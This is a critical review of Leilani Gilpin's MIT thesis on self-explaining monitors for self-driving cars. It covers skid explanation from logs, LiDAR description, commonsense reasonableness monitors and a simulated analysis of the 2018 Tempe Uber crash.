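# Leilani Gilpin's MIT thesis "Anomaly Detection Through Explanations"

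## Sussman's methods and the first program: explaining a skid from a car's log

Leilani Gilpin's *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020) is a doctoral thesis in computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its supervisors were Gerald Jay Sussman, co-author of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, and Lalana Kagal, a research scientist at MIT's computer science laboratory. The thesis proposes that the parts of a complex machine should check their own behaviour and each other's, produce reasons in a shared symbolic language, and use those reasons to resolve conflicts between parts. Its main example is a self-driving car.

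Engineers usually make a machine safe by testing it and, where they can, by proving things about it. Gilpin observes that neither method can cover every way of failing. For example, the rule that a pedestrian is safe after looking both ways and seeing no car leaves out falling meteorites, for which Gilpin cites lifetime odds of death of 1 in 1.6 million. Gilpin therefore works on a second safeguard, programs that monitor the machine while it runs.

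Gilpin describes two ways a machine with many parts can fail. One subsystem can produce nonsense by itself, as when a car's vision software reports a mailbox crossing the street. Or subsystems can disagree and have no way to resolve it, which is how Gilpin interprets the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Such disagreements are hard to resolve partly because vision software outputs words such as "bicycle" while a brake controller outputs numbers, and nothing in the car can weigh one against the other. Gilpin wants explanations primarily for the machine itself, whereas most work on explainable AI aims them at human users.

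The thesis gives fixed meanings to the terms error, failure, justification and explanation. Gilpin illustrates the first two with an off-by-one bug, in which a loop runs one time too many or too few. If the extra step overwrites memory that nothing uses, the program's internal state is incorrect, which is an error, though a harmless one in this case. If it overwrites a value that a safety-critical process needs, and the machine visibly misbehaves, it is a failure. The faulty line of code may be identical in both cases, so a monitor needs information about what the memory is used for to distinguish them. A justification states whether some behaviour is reasonable and gives the supporting reasons. An explanation is a justification that adds causes, context or consequences, and so answers a "why" question.

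### What Gilpin took from Sussman's circle

Much of the machinery is decades older than the thesis. *AMORD* (de Kleer, Doyle and colleagues, 1977), which Sussman co-wrote with four others, presented a rule-based problem solver that stores a justification with every fact it holds. When a rule adds a fact, the program records which earlier facts the rule relied on. If one of those later turns out to be wrong, the program stops treating as true anything that depended on it and has no other support. In one of the manual's examples, the program first assumes that a traffic light is green, on a justification labelled "Optimism". Evidence against green makes it fall back to yellow, and evidence against yellow leaves red, with the label "Rats". The WHY command prints the immediate justification for a fact, and EXPLAIN prints the whole proof. Gilpin later wrote monitoring rules in AIR, a descendant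 of this system whose name stands for "AMORD In RDF" (RDF is a web standard for storing facts as subject, predicate and object).

The arithmetic comes from Johan de Kleer, the first-named author of the AMORD paper. His thesis, *Causal and Teleological Reasoning in Circuit Recognition*, which Sussman supervised, showed how a program could explain an electronic circuit by combining the behaviour of its components. Kenneth Forbus, in *Qualitative process theory*, called it the best qualitative physics available in 1979. The method discards magnitudes and keeps the direction of change. An MIT memo from the same project, *Causal Reasoning and Rationalization in Electronics* (1978), describes a program whose only values are unknown, unchanging, increasing and decreasing. The sum of two increasing quantities is increasing, but the sum of an increasing and a decreasing quantity is unknown, because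 it depends on the discarded magnitudes.

The memo adds a caution that also applies to Gilpin's work. Several causal stories may fit one circuit. Measurements can identify the right one, but the memo calls it a "rationalization" because it explains the circuit's behaviour without guaranteeing it.

Propagators are the newest of the borrowed tools. *The Art of the Propagator* (Radul and Sussman, 2009) describes them as small independent programs that communicate through shared storage called cells. Each propagator monitors some cells and adds whatever it can deduce to others. A cell can merge partial information from several sources, whereas a variable in an ordinary programming language gets its value from a single source.

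Their worked example is an old puzzle, finding the height of a building with a barometer. Comparing the barometer's shadow with the building's puts the height between 44.5 and 49.0 metres. Dropping the barometer from the roof and timing the fall puts it between 41.2 and 47.2. The cell for the height intersects the two ranges, keeps 44.5 to 47.2, and records that both experiments support the answer. If the timing is less precise, the fall does not narrow the range, and the cell records only the shadow comparison as support. If the building's superintendent then gives the exact height, 45 metres, the network also works backwards from it and narrows the fall time to between 3.026 and 3.032 seconds.

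Both features help explain a car's behavior, because a network that works backwards can get from an observed effect to a possible cause, and the record of sources provides material for the explanation. Gilpin also uses conflicts between the model's deductions and the recorded data, which mean that either the model is inadequate or some part of the real mechanism is not working properly. However, Radul and Sussman show that in their simplest version, the record sometimes lists a source that contributed nothing to the final answer.

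Gilpin describes the car program as a model of the "mind" of a car, with anti-lock braking, power steering and obstacle detection as its parts. This view of the car comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whose *Society of Mind* treats a mind as a collection of simple parts that do different jobs and use different internal languages.

It is harder to establish how much of the thesis's purpose, as distinct from its tools, came from Sussman. Sussman did hold similar views when Gilpin was starting at MIT. In *A conversation with Sussman on AI and asynchronous programming*, Lemmer-Webber (2015) recounted from memory a talk with Sussman at a party a couple of weeks earlier, and warned that the wording was not exact. In this account, Sussman had no interest in black-box AI and wanted "software that's accountable", meaning software that can state why it acted, what it expected to happen and what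 happened instead. If an AI-driven car went off the road, Sussman would rather take the AI to court than its developer. When asked where a student convinced by this should begin, Sussman recommended the propagator paper.

In the abstract, Gilpin looks forward to explanations that people can challenge "in an adversarial proceeding", and the first program runs on propagators, so the resemblance is close, but it remains an inference. The thesis documents the supervision, the borrowed software and a period at the research centre PARC, where Gilpin learned from de Kleer. In the acknowledgements, Gilpin thanks Sussman for lessons in thinking slowly and clearly and credits Kagal with many of the implementation choices, but does not say whose idea the accountable machine was.

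### From the log to a printed explanation

The first program explains an accident after it happens, using only the car's log. Police, insurers and the people hurt will want to know what happened and, if a person and a machine shared the driving, which of them to hold accountable.

Gilpin and collaborators used the Unity game engine to build a simulated car, with tyre friction and basic internal parts, and a highway interchange modelled on an off-ramp of Route 95 in Massachusetts. They wanted to simulate an oversteering skid, in which the rear tyres lose their grip while the front tyres keep theirs. Braking in a fast bend can cause one. Gilpin drove the simulated car through four runs of this skid.

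The simulator writes its log in the format of a CAN bus, the internal network that a real car's electronic controllers use to share their states. It takes a snapshot of nine readings every 0.005 seconds, so ten seconds of driving produce 18,000 readings. The program smooths the data and then applies simple rules to find stretches when the car was braking, accelerating or turning. The acceleration rule, for instance, checks whether a reading has increased since the last snapshot.

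The thesis is inconsistent about what the brake values mean. In the text, 0 means "not engaged" and 1 means "engaged", but the printed rule for braking tests for 0, and the summary of the skid contains values such as 0.35, which are neither. Anyone rebuilding the program would have to resolve this first.

A skid is a combination of such stretches, and to find combinations Gilpin used the interval algebra of the computer scientist James Allen. It names the ways in which two periods can relate: one comes before the other, meets it, overlaps it, falls during it, starts it, finishes it or equals it. The program can thus search for turning that falls within a period of braking, or for a full stop at the end of one. What survives is an "interval of interest". The thesis prints a summary of one skid, from which the following entries come, with times counted from the first:

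| Seconds | Source | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | GPS | heading 321°, 60.3 mph |
| 1.17 | Driver | brake 0.35, steering 5.0 |
| 1.23 | Driver assistance | brake 0.4 |
| 2.53 | GPS | heading 354°, 52.1 mph |
| 4.64 | Driver | brake 0.90, steering 9.3 |
| 4.68 | Wheel-rate monitor | skid |
| 4.71 | GPS | heading 28°, 0.0 mph |
| 7.60 | GPS | heading 129°, 0.2 mph |
| 13.34 | (none given) | stopped |

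The driver brakes lightly into the bend and the assistance system activates. Then the driver brakes hard and steers more sharply, and within a twentieth of a second the wheel-rate monitor registers a skid. The car rotates another hundred degrees while its recorded speed stays near zero. The summary already contains the word "skid", so the models only have to supply the reason for it.

The program uses two models, both networks of propagators. The mechanical model covers the brakes, steering and engine, and works only with directions of change. For both models, Gilpin extended de Kleer's scheme to four small algebras, which cover increments, actions such as tightening and loosening, directions, and magnitudes. In the model of a tyre, the tyre rotates faster as its air pressure falls, because a soft tyre has a smaller effective radius and must turn more to cover the same ground. Some inferences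 work only one way. Pressing the brake pads slows a wheel, but a slowing wheel does not prove that anyone pressed them, since the car may be going uphill.

Gilpin demonstrates the mechanical model on an ordinary braking interval. When queried about the anti-lock brake hydraulics, the program reports that their pressure is increasing. It derives this from the sum of two inputs, the front brake pressure and the brake booster, and traces both to the braking change in the log. For the left front wheel, it reports that the rotation is decreasing, which comes directly from the log, with no intermediate deduction. These queries extend two commands of the propagator software, one for a cell's immediate value and one for everything that value depends on, much like AMORD's WHY and EXPLAIN.

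The mechanical model doesn't help explain a skid, because it can only show that some wheels are speeding up and others slowing down. The second model therefore calculates forces. A tyre's grip depends on the normal force, the force with which tyre and road press against each other. Braking shifts the car's weight towards the front tyres, and cornering shifts it towards the outside of the bend. The model uses the sideways and lengthwise accelerations from the log to estimate the forces on each wheel, compares them with a traction threshold, and turns the results back into words.

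Its printed explanation of the skid begins with the rear wheels, where the force has decreased and its magnitude exceeds the traction threshold. The rear wheels therefore lost traction, so friction where the tyres touch the road "MUST HAVE decreased", and so must the normal forces. The program then reports that this is consistent with the accelerometers, and that the normal force fell on the left front, left rear and right rear tyres and rose on the right front. In the output for a safe left turn, which Gilpin also prints, the normal force falls on both left tyres and rises on both right ones, so the tyre results differ only at the right rear.

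The explanation summarises a few thousand readings in a short, readable form, and every step can be checked. But it is weaker evidence than its wording suggests. Friction can also drop because the road is wet, so "must have" is too strong for an argument that infers a likely cause from an effect, which Gilpin elsewhere calls abductive. The agreement with the accelerometers adds little support, because the model computed its forces from the accelerations. The explanation also stops at the tyres and does not mention the brakes, although the log shows that both the driver and the assistance system braked before the skid, which an insurer would ask about.

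It is also unclear which run the text describes. The heading in the summary turns clockwise, to the right, but extra load on the right front tyre fits a left turn. The two printouts may come from different runs, or the simulator may use a different heading convention.

Gilpin did not score these explanations against known causes or compare them with a human expert's, so the four runs are only a demonstration. She acknowledges several other limits. The data are simulated and cannot contain every kind of failure. Because the two models are separate, the program cannot tell whether brakes or a hill slowed a car, or calculate the speed at which it would skid in a given bend. The explanations are static, and the models would need optimising before they could run in a moving car.

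### Describing what LiDAR detects

The skid program uses data about the car's own state but not its surroundings. To include those, Gilpin wrote an interpreter for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser light. The interpreter turns ten to twenty seconds of data into a qualitative description of the size and movement of nearby objects.

In the simulator the LiDAR unit sits on the car's roof and turns through a full circle. Every two degrees it sends out eleven pulses, from level down to ten degrees below, so a full turn gives 1,980 distances, with a special mark wherever a pulse hit nothing. An object shows up as a run of hits with an edge at either end. To find its width, the interpreter uses the law of cosines. If the distances to the two edges are d₁ and d₂ and the angle between them is θ, the width x satisfies

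x² = d₁² + d₂² − 2d₁d₂ cos θ.

For an object straight ahead the two distances are equal, and the equation becomes

cos θ = 1 − x²/(2d²).

For a car about 2 metres wide with its edges 4 metres away, cos θ = 1 − 4/32 = 0.875, so θ is about 29 degrees. The thesis misprints the left side of this formula as an inverse cosine, but its figure of 29.0 degrees is right. At one reading every two degrees, the car produces 14 or 15 consecutive hits. At 8 metres, the same car fills about 14 degrees and produces seven hits. Gilpin used the same equation as an approximation for a car off to one side, which is accurate enough when the output is a phrase like "somewhat close".

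These rules have an advantage over a neural network because they give a reason for each classification. For example, they classify an object as a vehicle because it is 2 metres wide, which is too wide for a pedestrian. The rules also need no training examples, so a system that had no examples of a person pushing a bicycle could still flag a wide, moving object for attention.

Gilpin and a collaborator, Zoe Lu, tried the interpreter on parallel parking, which has definite rules. The program checks that the gap is long enough, that the car backs up, that it swings in along an S-shaped path, and that it straightens out, each against a threshold. It can then report that the car parked safely, or that it made an error in backing up because its position exceeded the threshold for that step. The printed formula for the smallest usable gap adds a length to several areas, so an exponent of 2 is presumably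 missing. One success message reads that the "car length" exceeds the minimum space needed, but this must refer to the length of the gap. Gilpin tested only a few scenarios because a person had to steer the simulated car, and the thesis gives no success rate for them.

The method worked poorly on real data from nuScenes, a public set of recorded city driving from Boston and Singapore. The nuScenes LiDAR has 32 beams that each take 1,084 readings per turn, which gives 34,688 points in a snapshot, more than seventeen times as many as in the simulation. The interpreter had relied on empty directions on either side of an object to separate it from others, but only 40 to 50 points in a nuScenes scene hit nothing, so almost all objects appear joined together. Gilpin also had to leave out beams that bounced off the car itself or the ground. Edge detection on each beam found about half the objects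 in a scene, missing distant ones and merging neighbours. A first attempt at thinning out the points did not help.

Gilpin avoided this problem by not detecting objects at all. The nuScenes annotations already give every object a box of known size and position, and the interpreter turns those boxes into words. A traffic cone becomes "behind, to the right, short, not moving", and a pedestrian "to the right, far away, small, slowly moving". The descriptions are sensible, but the hard part of perception, deciding which points belong to one object, is finished before the program starts. Gilpin's later tests of the full architecture on nuScenes take their LiDAR descriptions from the same boxes, so they don't show how the architecture would handle a raw scan.

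## 2018 to 2019: checking one subsystem against common sense

The skid program could explain a car's behaviour because Gilpin had built models of its tyres, brakes and steering. Nobody has a comparable model of a neural network that labels camera images, and a planning program from an outside supplier may be a trade secret. Gilpin wrote reasonableness monitors for such opaque subsystems. A monitor has access only to the subsystem's output, which it compares with rules and everyday facts. It then reports whether the output is reasonable and why.

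In *Reasonableness Monitors*, Gilpin (2018) originally wanted every part of a machine to explain the observed behaviour of the parts it works with, in light of their shared goal. If one could find no explanation, that would be evidence that a part had failed or been subverted, or that communication had broken down. The monitors of 2018 and 2019 each check only a single subsystem and have no information about its neighbours. Gilpin built the first with Jamie Macbeth and Evelyn Florentine, for software that describes scenes in words, and then a general version with Kagal.

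### From a sentence to a verdict

The first monitor takes an English sentence as input, such as "a mailbox crosses the street". A standard language-processing library labels each word's part of speech, and a short hand-written grammar groups the words into phrases. This gives a subject ("a mailbox"), a verb ("crosses") and an object ("the street").

The monitor then has to identify the kind of event the verb describes. Gilpin used conceptual dependency, a theory by the AI researcher Roger Schank that reduces verbs to a small set of primitive acts. She needed only the physical ones, because image descriptions contain actions and rarely thoughts. These include INGEST (taking something in), EXPEL (putting something out), GRASP (taking hold of something) and PROPEL (applying a force to something). Schank also separates moving a part of one's own body (MOVE) from changing place (PTRANS), but Gilpin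 struggled to find words that would tell the two apart, so she merged them under the name MOVE.

The monitor matches verbs to acts using ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts stored as relations between words, such as "dog IsA animal". Gilpin gave each act one or more anchor words, and the monitor follows IsA links from the verb to the nearest anchor. The verb "cross", for example, leads to MOVE. The choice of anchors depends on ConceptNet's coverage as well as on meaning. Few links lead to "ingest", so Gilpin added "eat" and "drink".

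The monitor sorts nouns into broad categories in a similar way, and a hand-made table states which categories can perform or undergo each act. These are its main rows:

| Category | Can perform | Can undergo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | all five acts | GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Animal | all five acts | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Vehicle | all five acts | MOVE, PROPEL |
| Plant | none | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
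| Object | GRASP | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Weather | PROPEL | none |

A mailbox is an object, and objects cannot perform MOVE, so the monitor rejects the sentence and reports that conflict as the reason. It also rejects "a man pushes the wind", because wind is not in any category of things that can be pushed. The table has some oddities, such as allowing vehicles to eat and listing nothing that can be expelled.

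Adding "in a hurricane" to the mailbox sentence reverses the monitor's judgment. The parser stores the phrase as context, and the monitor finds "hurricane" in a hard-coded list of extreme conditions that also includes earthquakes, tornadoes and floods. An outside force can push something that cannot move by itself, so the monitor changes the act from MOVE to PROPEL and accepts the sentence.

Gilpin writes that the mailbox satisfies the constraints for PROPEL. According to the table, an object can undergo PROPEL but not perform it, while weather can perform it. The mailbox therefore satisfies the constraints only if it becomes the thing being moved and the hurricane becomes the actor, a step Gilpin doesn't state. The rules also don't account for weight, so an anvil crossing the street in a hurricane would pass too.

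"Lisa kicked the ball" describes two acts, a push by Lisa and a movement of the ball, but the monitor cannot split the verb by itself. Gilpin hard-coded the split for "kick" and a few other verbs, which lengthens the explanation without changing the verdict. When a word has no suitable link in ConceptNet, the lookup code can assign a default category and record "Default anchor point" as the reason, so the monitor may still reach a definite verdict despite a gap in the database.

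### Triples, AIR rules and the driving manual

Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, separated the monitor from scene descriptions by requiring standard formats for facts and rules, so that engineers could attach it to other subsystems. Facts have to be in RDF, as three-part statements called triples. For example, the log for "a wall crossing the street" contains a MOVE with the actor "a wall", the object "the street" and the verb "cross". Rules have to be in AIR, which, like AMORD, keeps the reasons for each conclusion. A Python program then combines those reasons into an English sentence.

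Their second application checked a car's plans. The log now records the car's previous state, its intended next state, traffic lights, pedestrians and weather, and the list of acts also includes yielding, stopping and turning. One log in the thesis comes from a nuScenes scene in which a car stays stopped at a red light while a woman, with a man beside her, pushes an object across its path.

Gilpin took the driving rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual. A script flagged sentences containing "if", "then", "else" or "because" and produced 221 rules, which Gilpin filtered down to 90 using criteria the thesis does not give. The script printed in the appendix only counts candidate sentences, and it includes only those with "if". The keyword search would miss an instruction such as "never pass a stopped school bus", which contains none of the four words.

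Keeping the rules in a separate file makes them easy to replace. For example, Massachusetts allows right turns on red, but most junctions in greater Boston forbid them. An engineer could change that rule without changing the rest of the monitor.

The rules are also easy to get wrong. The pedestrian rule printed in the thesis chapter has its outcomes reversed, so that the car complies with the safe-driving policy if a pedestrian is in its path and violates it if nobody is. The appendix and Gilpin (2019), *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, give the correct version, but the reversed one appears again in the slides of Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal (2020), *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. Even the corrected rule omits what the car is doing, so some other part of the program must distinguish driving on, which is unreasonable with a pedestrian in the road, from waiting.

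Extracting rules from manuals still needed people years later. In *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas extracted 709 rules from sixteen American and Australian manuals, including Arizona's rule to slow down in a severe dust storm. They chose the relevant pages and checked the rules by hand, and refined a subset. There was good reason to check the rules, because the program, as described, splits a single-clause sentence at "if" and takes the first part as the condition. Taken literally, this would turn "slow down if the road is wet" into a rule that the road is wet if you slow down.

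### What the tests measured

Gilpin had no deployed system to test the monitor on, so she wrote the test cases herself, drawing on interviews with potential customers. One set contains 100 scene descriptions, half reasonable and half not. Gilpin and Kagal report that the general monitor judged 82% of these correctly. They had reused the descriptions from the earlier version, so this was not a fresh test.

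The monitor rejected 10 of the 50 reasonable descriptions and accepted 8 of the 50 unreasonable ones. The thesis traces 14 of these 18 mistakes to ConceptNet and 4 to the parser. In the one mistake Gilpin gives in full, the monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street as reasonable because "a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own". ConceptNet listed hamburger as a kind of food and food as a kind of animal, so the monitor concluded that a hamburger is an animal. Gilpin remarks that the reasoning is sound but the judgement is wrong. The printed reasons make the fault easy to find, which a verdict of "reasonable" alone would not have done.

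The even split makes the monitor look better as a warning device than it would be in use, because most of what a working vision system reports is sensible. Suppose one description in a hundred were nonsense and the monitor made mistakes at the same rates. Out of 10,000 descriptions, it would catch 84 of the 100 bad ones and also reject 1,980 good ones, about 24 false alarms for each real one. A car could not brake for all of those, so a usable monitor would need a far lower rate of false alarms. The rates come from a small, artificial set and may not carry over.

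The other test set has 24 vehicle actions, and the monitor judged all of them correctly. Gilpin generated them by combining four traffic light states (red, yellow, green or no light) with three motions (forward, turn or stop) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The set covers every combination of those conditions, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as their author intended, but not how they would handle a cyclist, a broken light or a police officer directing traffic. Gilpin and Kagal expected that the more complex rules of a working vehicle might lower the accuracy.

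Gilpin also asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half the explanations were about driving plans and half about scene descriptions, and the monitor's verdicts were split equally between reasonable and unreasonable. One explanation reads, "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own." In another, the monitor classes a tree hitting a car in a storm as reasonable because a storm can propel a stationary object.

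The average rating was 3.94. People rated explanations of reasonable verdicts slightly higher than those of unreasonable ones, and scene descriptions slightly higher than driving plans, but neither difference was statistically significant.

In *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, Gilpin aimed to make the explanations "useful" and measured this by whether people found them convincing. But people may find a false explanation convincing or a true one unconvincing. Most of the raters would also have already known that laptops do not walk. Their scores suggest that the monitor writes acceptable English and gives sensible reasons in easy cases, but do not show whether the explanations would help someone decide a doubtful case. Gilpin reports no comparison with explanations written by a person or another program.

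### A plausible output and its cause

One objection is that the monitor explains why an output is plausible or implausible, but not why the network produced it. If the vision software reports a mailbox crossing the street, the monitor can flag the report as implausible because mailboxes do not move. It cannot show that the network mistook, say, a cyclist's jacket for a mailbox. An engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know what caused the error.

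Gilpin replies that the second kind is often unavailable. Diagnostic programs need access to the mechanism and knowledge of how it works, but a subsystem's internals may be unreadable, or its owner may keep them secret. The monitor therefore assumes little about the internals and makes a final check of the output. She adds that monitoring should not be invasive, so that engineers can attach it to a system that already works.

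I find this a good defence of checking outputs, since a car can reject a report of a moving mailbox without knowing where the report came from. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the monitor produces explanations. In the thesis's terms, most of what the monitor produces is justification, because an explanation must add something such as context or a cause. The hurricane adds some context for the mailbox, but the monitor doesn't give the cause of the network's decision.

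Because of the same gap, the monitor misses captions that are reasonable but wrong about the picture. If the software reports a dog crossing the street when a child is crossing it, the monitor will approve the caption and output a convincing reason. Gilpin notes that real captioning systems often make such mistakes and says that checking for them is much harder. She had not tried the monitor on machine-generated captions. She also thought reasonableness should be a score, not a yes or no, and was exploring measures of the distance between words to do this.

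Gilpin planned to address the missing causes with methods that examine a network's internal representations, model the causal links among them, and build that model into the monitor. The thesis describes this as ongoing work and gives no results.

### Learning rules from repeated errors

Hand-written rules take time to maintain, and drivers keep running into situations the manual doesn't cover. Gilpin's example is a car flashing its high beams, which may mean "turn on your headlights" or "watch out", depending on the circumstances. So she added a program that turns errors in a car's log into new rules.

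Chen (2019) built the test vehicle, a small robot car, for a master's thesis at MIT by mounting a camera, LiDAR, an accelerometer and a computer on the frame of a remote-controlled car. It drove around red, yellow and green cones in a laboratory basement. The cones stood four feet apart and represented a traffic light changing colour. The monitor logged an error whenever the colours came in an order the rules did not allow.

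The car drove each of 15 cone sequences three times, for 45 runs. Five sequences were normal, five contained an error that the program should treat as an exception, and five contained a repeated error that it should learn as a rule. Gilpin reports that the program handled each group as intended, learning new rules only for the repeated errors. The car sometimes detected the same cone twice, but this caused no problems because seeing one colour twice in a row is not an error.

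To make a rule, the program first scores the sentiment of the logged explanation from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and lets through anything neutral or positive. It also checks whether the error has occurred more than once. It then looks for a word such as "before", "after" or "because" and makes a triple from that word and the text on either side, so "Red appeared after green" becomes "red, after, green". It writes the triple as an AIR rule and appends it to the monitor's rule file.

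The sentiment score is supposed to filter out explanations that sound dangerous or erroneous, but it fails on examples in Gilpin's thesis. "I saw a yellow light and nothing good happened" scores +3, and the same sentence with "nothing bad happened" scores −3. The scorer evidently counts "good" and "bad" but ignores "nothing", so it would filter out the harmless event and keep the other.

The sentence "I saw a car run a red light" scores 0, which also permits a rule. The program would fail to make a rule from it only because the sentence contains no "before", "after" or "because". Most of the explanations in the experiment were also neutral, so the runs mainly tested whether the program could count repetitions.

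Repetition is a poor guide to what is acceptable. In the log that Gilpin prints, red follows green twice with no yellow in between, and the program writes a rule that permits it. On a real road, a light that skips yellow is probably faulty, and a monitor should keep reporting it. In the text, Gilpin describes the new rule differently, as allowing green after yellow. The printed rule, read literally, also makes every other order of colours a violation of the learned policy.

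Gilpin gives a more dangerous case. A car may detect emergency vehicles driving through red lights many times, and it must not learn that it may do the same. The rule learner does not use context such as which vehicle ran the light. Gilpin says that for real driving, a person would have to verify what the system learns. In the experiment, the program added its new rules to the monitor's file without that check.

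## 2020: an architecture that reconciles disagreeing subsystems

A monitor that checks one subsystem cannot resolve a conflict between two. If the camera software reports a bicycle and the LiDAR reports something the size of a van, each output may be reasonable on its own. Gilpin built an architecture called Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE) to resolve such conflicts. It puts a reasonableness monitor around each subsystem and adds an explanation synthesizer, a program that compares the monitors' reasons and decides which to accept.

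### Committees of people and committees of parts

Gilpin modelled ADE on the way human organisations divide work among committees. Members of a good committee see one another's work, so they can correct a colleague's mistakes or, if necessary, expel the colleague. This is less efficient than giving each task to one person, but one bad member can't easily ruin the result. People who sit on two committees pass information between them, which helps because committees with different jobs may share little technical vocabulary. Each committee has a supervisor, who sets its goals and checks its performance. If the supervisor goes wrong, the members can complain as a group to a higher committee on which the supervisor sits.

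The program implements only part of this architecture. The synthesizer supervises three subsystems: vision, LiDAR and "tactics", Gilpin's name for the brakes, steering and power together. Tactics is the only committee with several members, and the program treats it as one subsystem. Gilpin writes that the subsystems monitor each other, but each monitor applies its own rules to its own subsystem, and the synthesizer makes the comparison.

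The program also has no way to report a faulty synthesizer. Gilpin's remedy is to remove, reorder or add priorities, which a person has to do by hand.

### Describe, check, reconcile

ADE first translates every output into a qualitative description. The vision software already produces words. The LiDAR interpreter supplies the size and movement of nearby objects, and the skid program's methods summarise what the car has been doing.

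Each monitor then adds commonsense facts to its description and applies its rules. One vision rule accepts a moving object if it is an animal. One tactics rule is that a car at high speed should not stop suddenly, and another is that a turn is safe if the car slows down and changes direction slowly. A monitor judges an output unreasonable when no rule shows that it is reasonable, so it can misjudge a true report if a rule is missing. It therefore matters that the synthesizer discounts an unreasonable output instead of discarding it.

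In the last step the synthesizer looks for conflicts. If it finds none, it writes a summary. If it finds one, it tests the reasons against an ordered list of goals:

1. Passenger safety
2. Passengers' perceived safety
3. Passenger comfort
4. Efficiency, such as a quick route

The list is meant to identify which errors matter. A car that glides through a stop sign with nobody around breaks a rule, but Gilpin does not count this as a failure because it has no consequences. A car also should not brake for a drifting plastic bag. Gilpin notes that self-driving cars have a reputation for jerky stopping and starting, and that many manufacturers responded by making their software ignore any object it detects with low confidence. She wanted the car to reason about which objects are dangerous instead.

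Gilpin implemented only one of the four goals, passenger safety, arguing that it is sufficient for detecting failures that can cause harm. But all four goals concern people inside the car, so the synthesizer accounts for a pedestrian only as a possible danger to the passengers.

### The safety goal as a tree

The passenger-safety goal has two parts. The car must keep the same qualitative velocity from one state to the next, and no object may be a threat in either state. Gilpin defines a threat in first-order logic. For an object x in a state s,

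threat(x, s) ⇔ moving(x, s) ∧ near(x, s) ∧ large(x, s).

The double arrow means that an object is a threat if and only if it has all three properties.

To test the goal, the synthesizer uses backward chaining. It starts from the statement it wants to establish, finds a rule that concludes it, and replaces the statement with the rule's conditions. It repeats this until it reaches facts that it can look up among the monitors' reasons. For two successive states s and t, the result is a tree like this:

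```
The passenger is safe from s to t
  AND
    the car has velocity V in s
    t comes directly after s
    the car has velocity V in t
    OR (x is still, x is distant, x is not large) in s
    OR (x is still, x is distant, x is not large) in t
```

Every condition under AND must hold, but only one of the alternatives under OR has to. The OR branches come from negating the definition of a threat. A threat must be moving, near and large, so an object that lacks any one of these properties is not a threat.

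Suppose a lorry has stopped across the lane ahead. It is large and near, but the OR branches hold because it is not moving. If the car keeps the same speed and direction, every condition in the tree holds, and the synthesizer concludes that the passenger is safe, although the car is about to hit the lorry. Gilpin also writes that a car should stop for any large object it cannot identify, which is a better rule than the formula. If movement were measured relative to the car, the lorry would count as a threat, but so would every parked car along the street.

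A small child running into the road is moving and near, but not large, so the rule doesn't count the child as a threat either. Adding children to the definition would fix this case, but the omission also follows from the priorities, since a child poses little danger to the people in the car. The rule does count a bus travelling normally in the next lane as a threat, because the bus is moving, near and large. The rule leaves out an object's direction, which usually determines whether a car will hit it.

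These mistakes are easy to find because the rule is short and anyone can read it. But the rule as printed is unsafe to use in a car.

### The Tempe crash in simulation

Gilpin's main test of ADE is the crash of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Gilpin worked from the preliminary report by investigators, who wrote that the car's software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle.

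She and her colleagues rebuilt the scene in CARLA, an open-source simulator for self-driving research, and ran ADE on the resulting log. The three monitors gave these results:

| Subsystem | Description | Judgement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | One object, labelled vehicle, bicycle and unknown | Unreasonable | Discount |
| LiDAR | A large, moving object | Reasonable | Avoid |
| Tactics | Fast and straight for the last ten seconds | Reasonable | Proceed |

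The synthesizer then printed "The best option is to veer and slow down," along with statements that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly, that the vision system was inconsistent, and that the LiDAR data provided a strong reason to avoid the object.

The monitors had largely settled one of the two conflicts, between vision and LiDAR, before the synthesizer started, because the vision monitor had already recommended discounting its own subsystem. Gilpin describes the vision system as confused rather than corrupted. Its labels contradict each other, but they all refer to the same place, which supports the LiDAR's detection of something there.

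The synthesizer had to use the priorities to resolve the conflict between LiDAR and tactics, because the two subsystems recommended opposite actions and their monitors had judged both reasonable. The object LiDAR detected was moving, near and large, so none of the alternatives in the OR branch held and the safety goal failed. The synthesizer recorded the object as a threat, and this new fact outweighed the recommendation to proceed. Gilpin prints only some of the LiDAR monitor's reasons, and nearness is not among them, although the rule requires it.

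The source of the advice to veer is less clear. The tree contains no actions, only tests of whether the passenger is safe, and the thesis does not show how a failed goal leads to a manoeuvre. The advice probably came from the tactics rules about sudden stops and gradual turns. It also violates the safety goal as written, because a car that veers and slows down does not keep its velocity. Gilpin's prose, however, forbids only sudden changes, which would allow a gentle turn.

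### What the investigators found

Gilpin calls failed communication among subsystems the root cause of the crash. In her account, the vision system's label kept changing, the LiDAR detected a moving object, and the mechanism for combining their outputs ignored the object. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a different account in its final report, which it adopted nine months before she submitted the thesis.

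The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, and traces both to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

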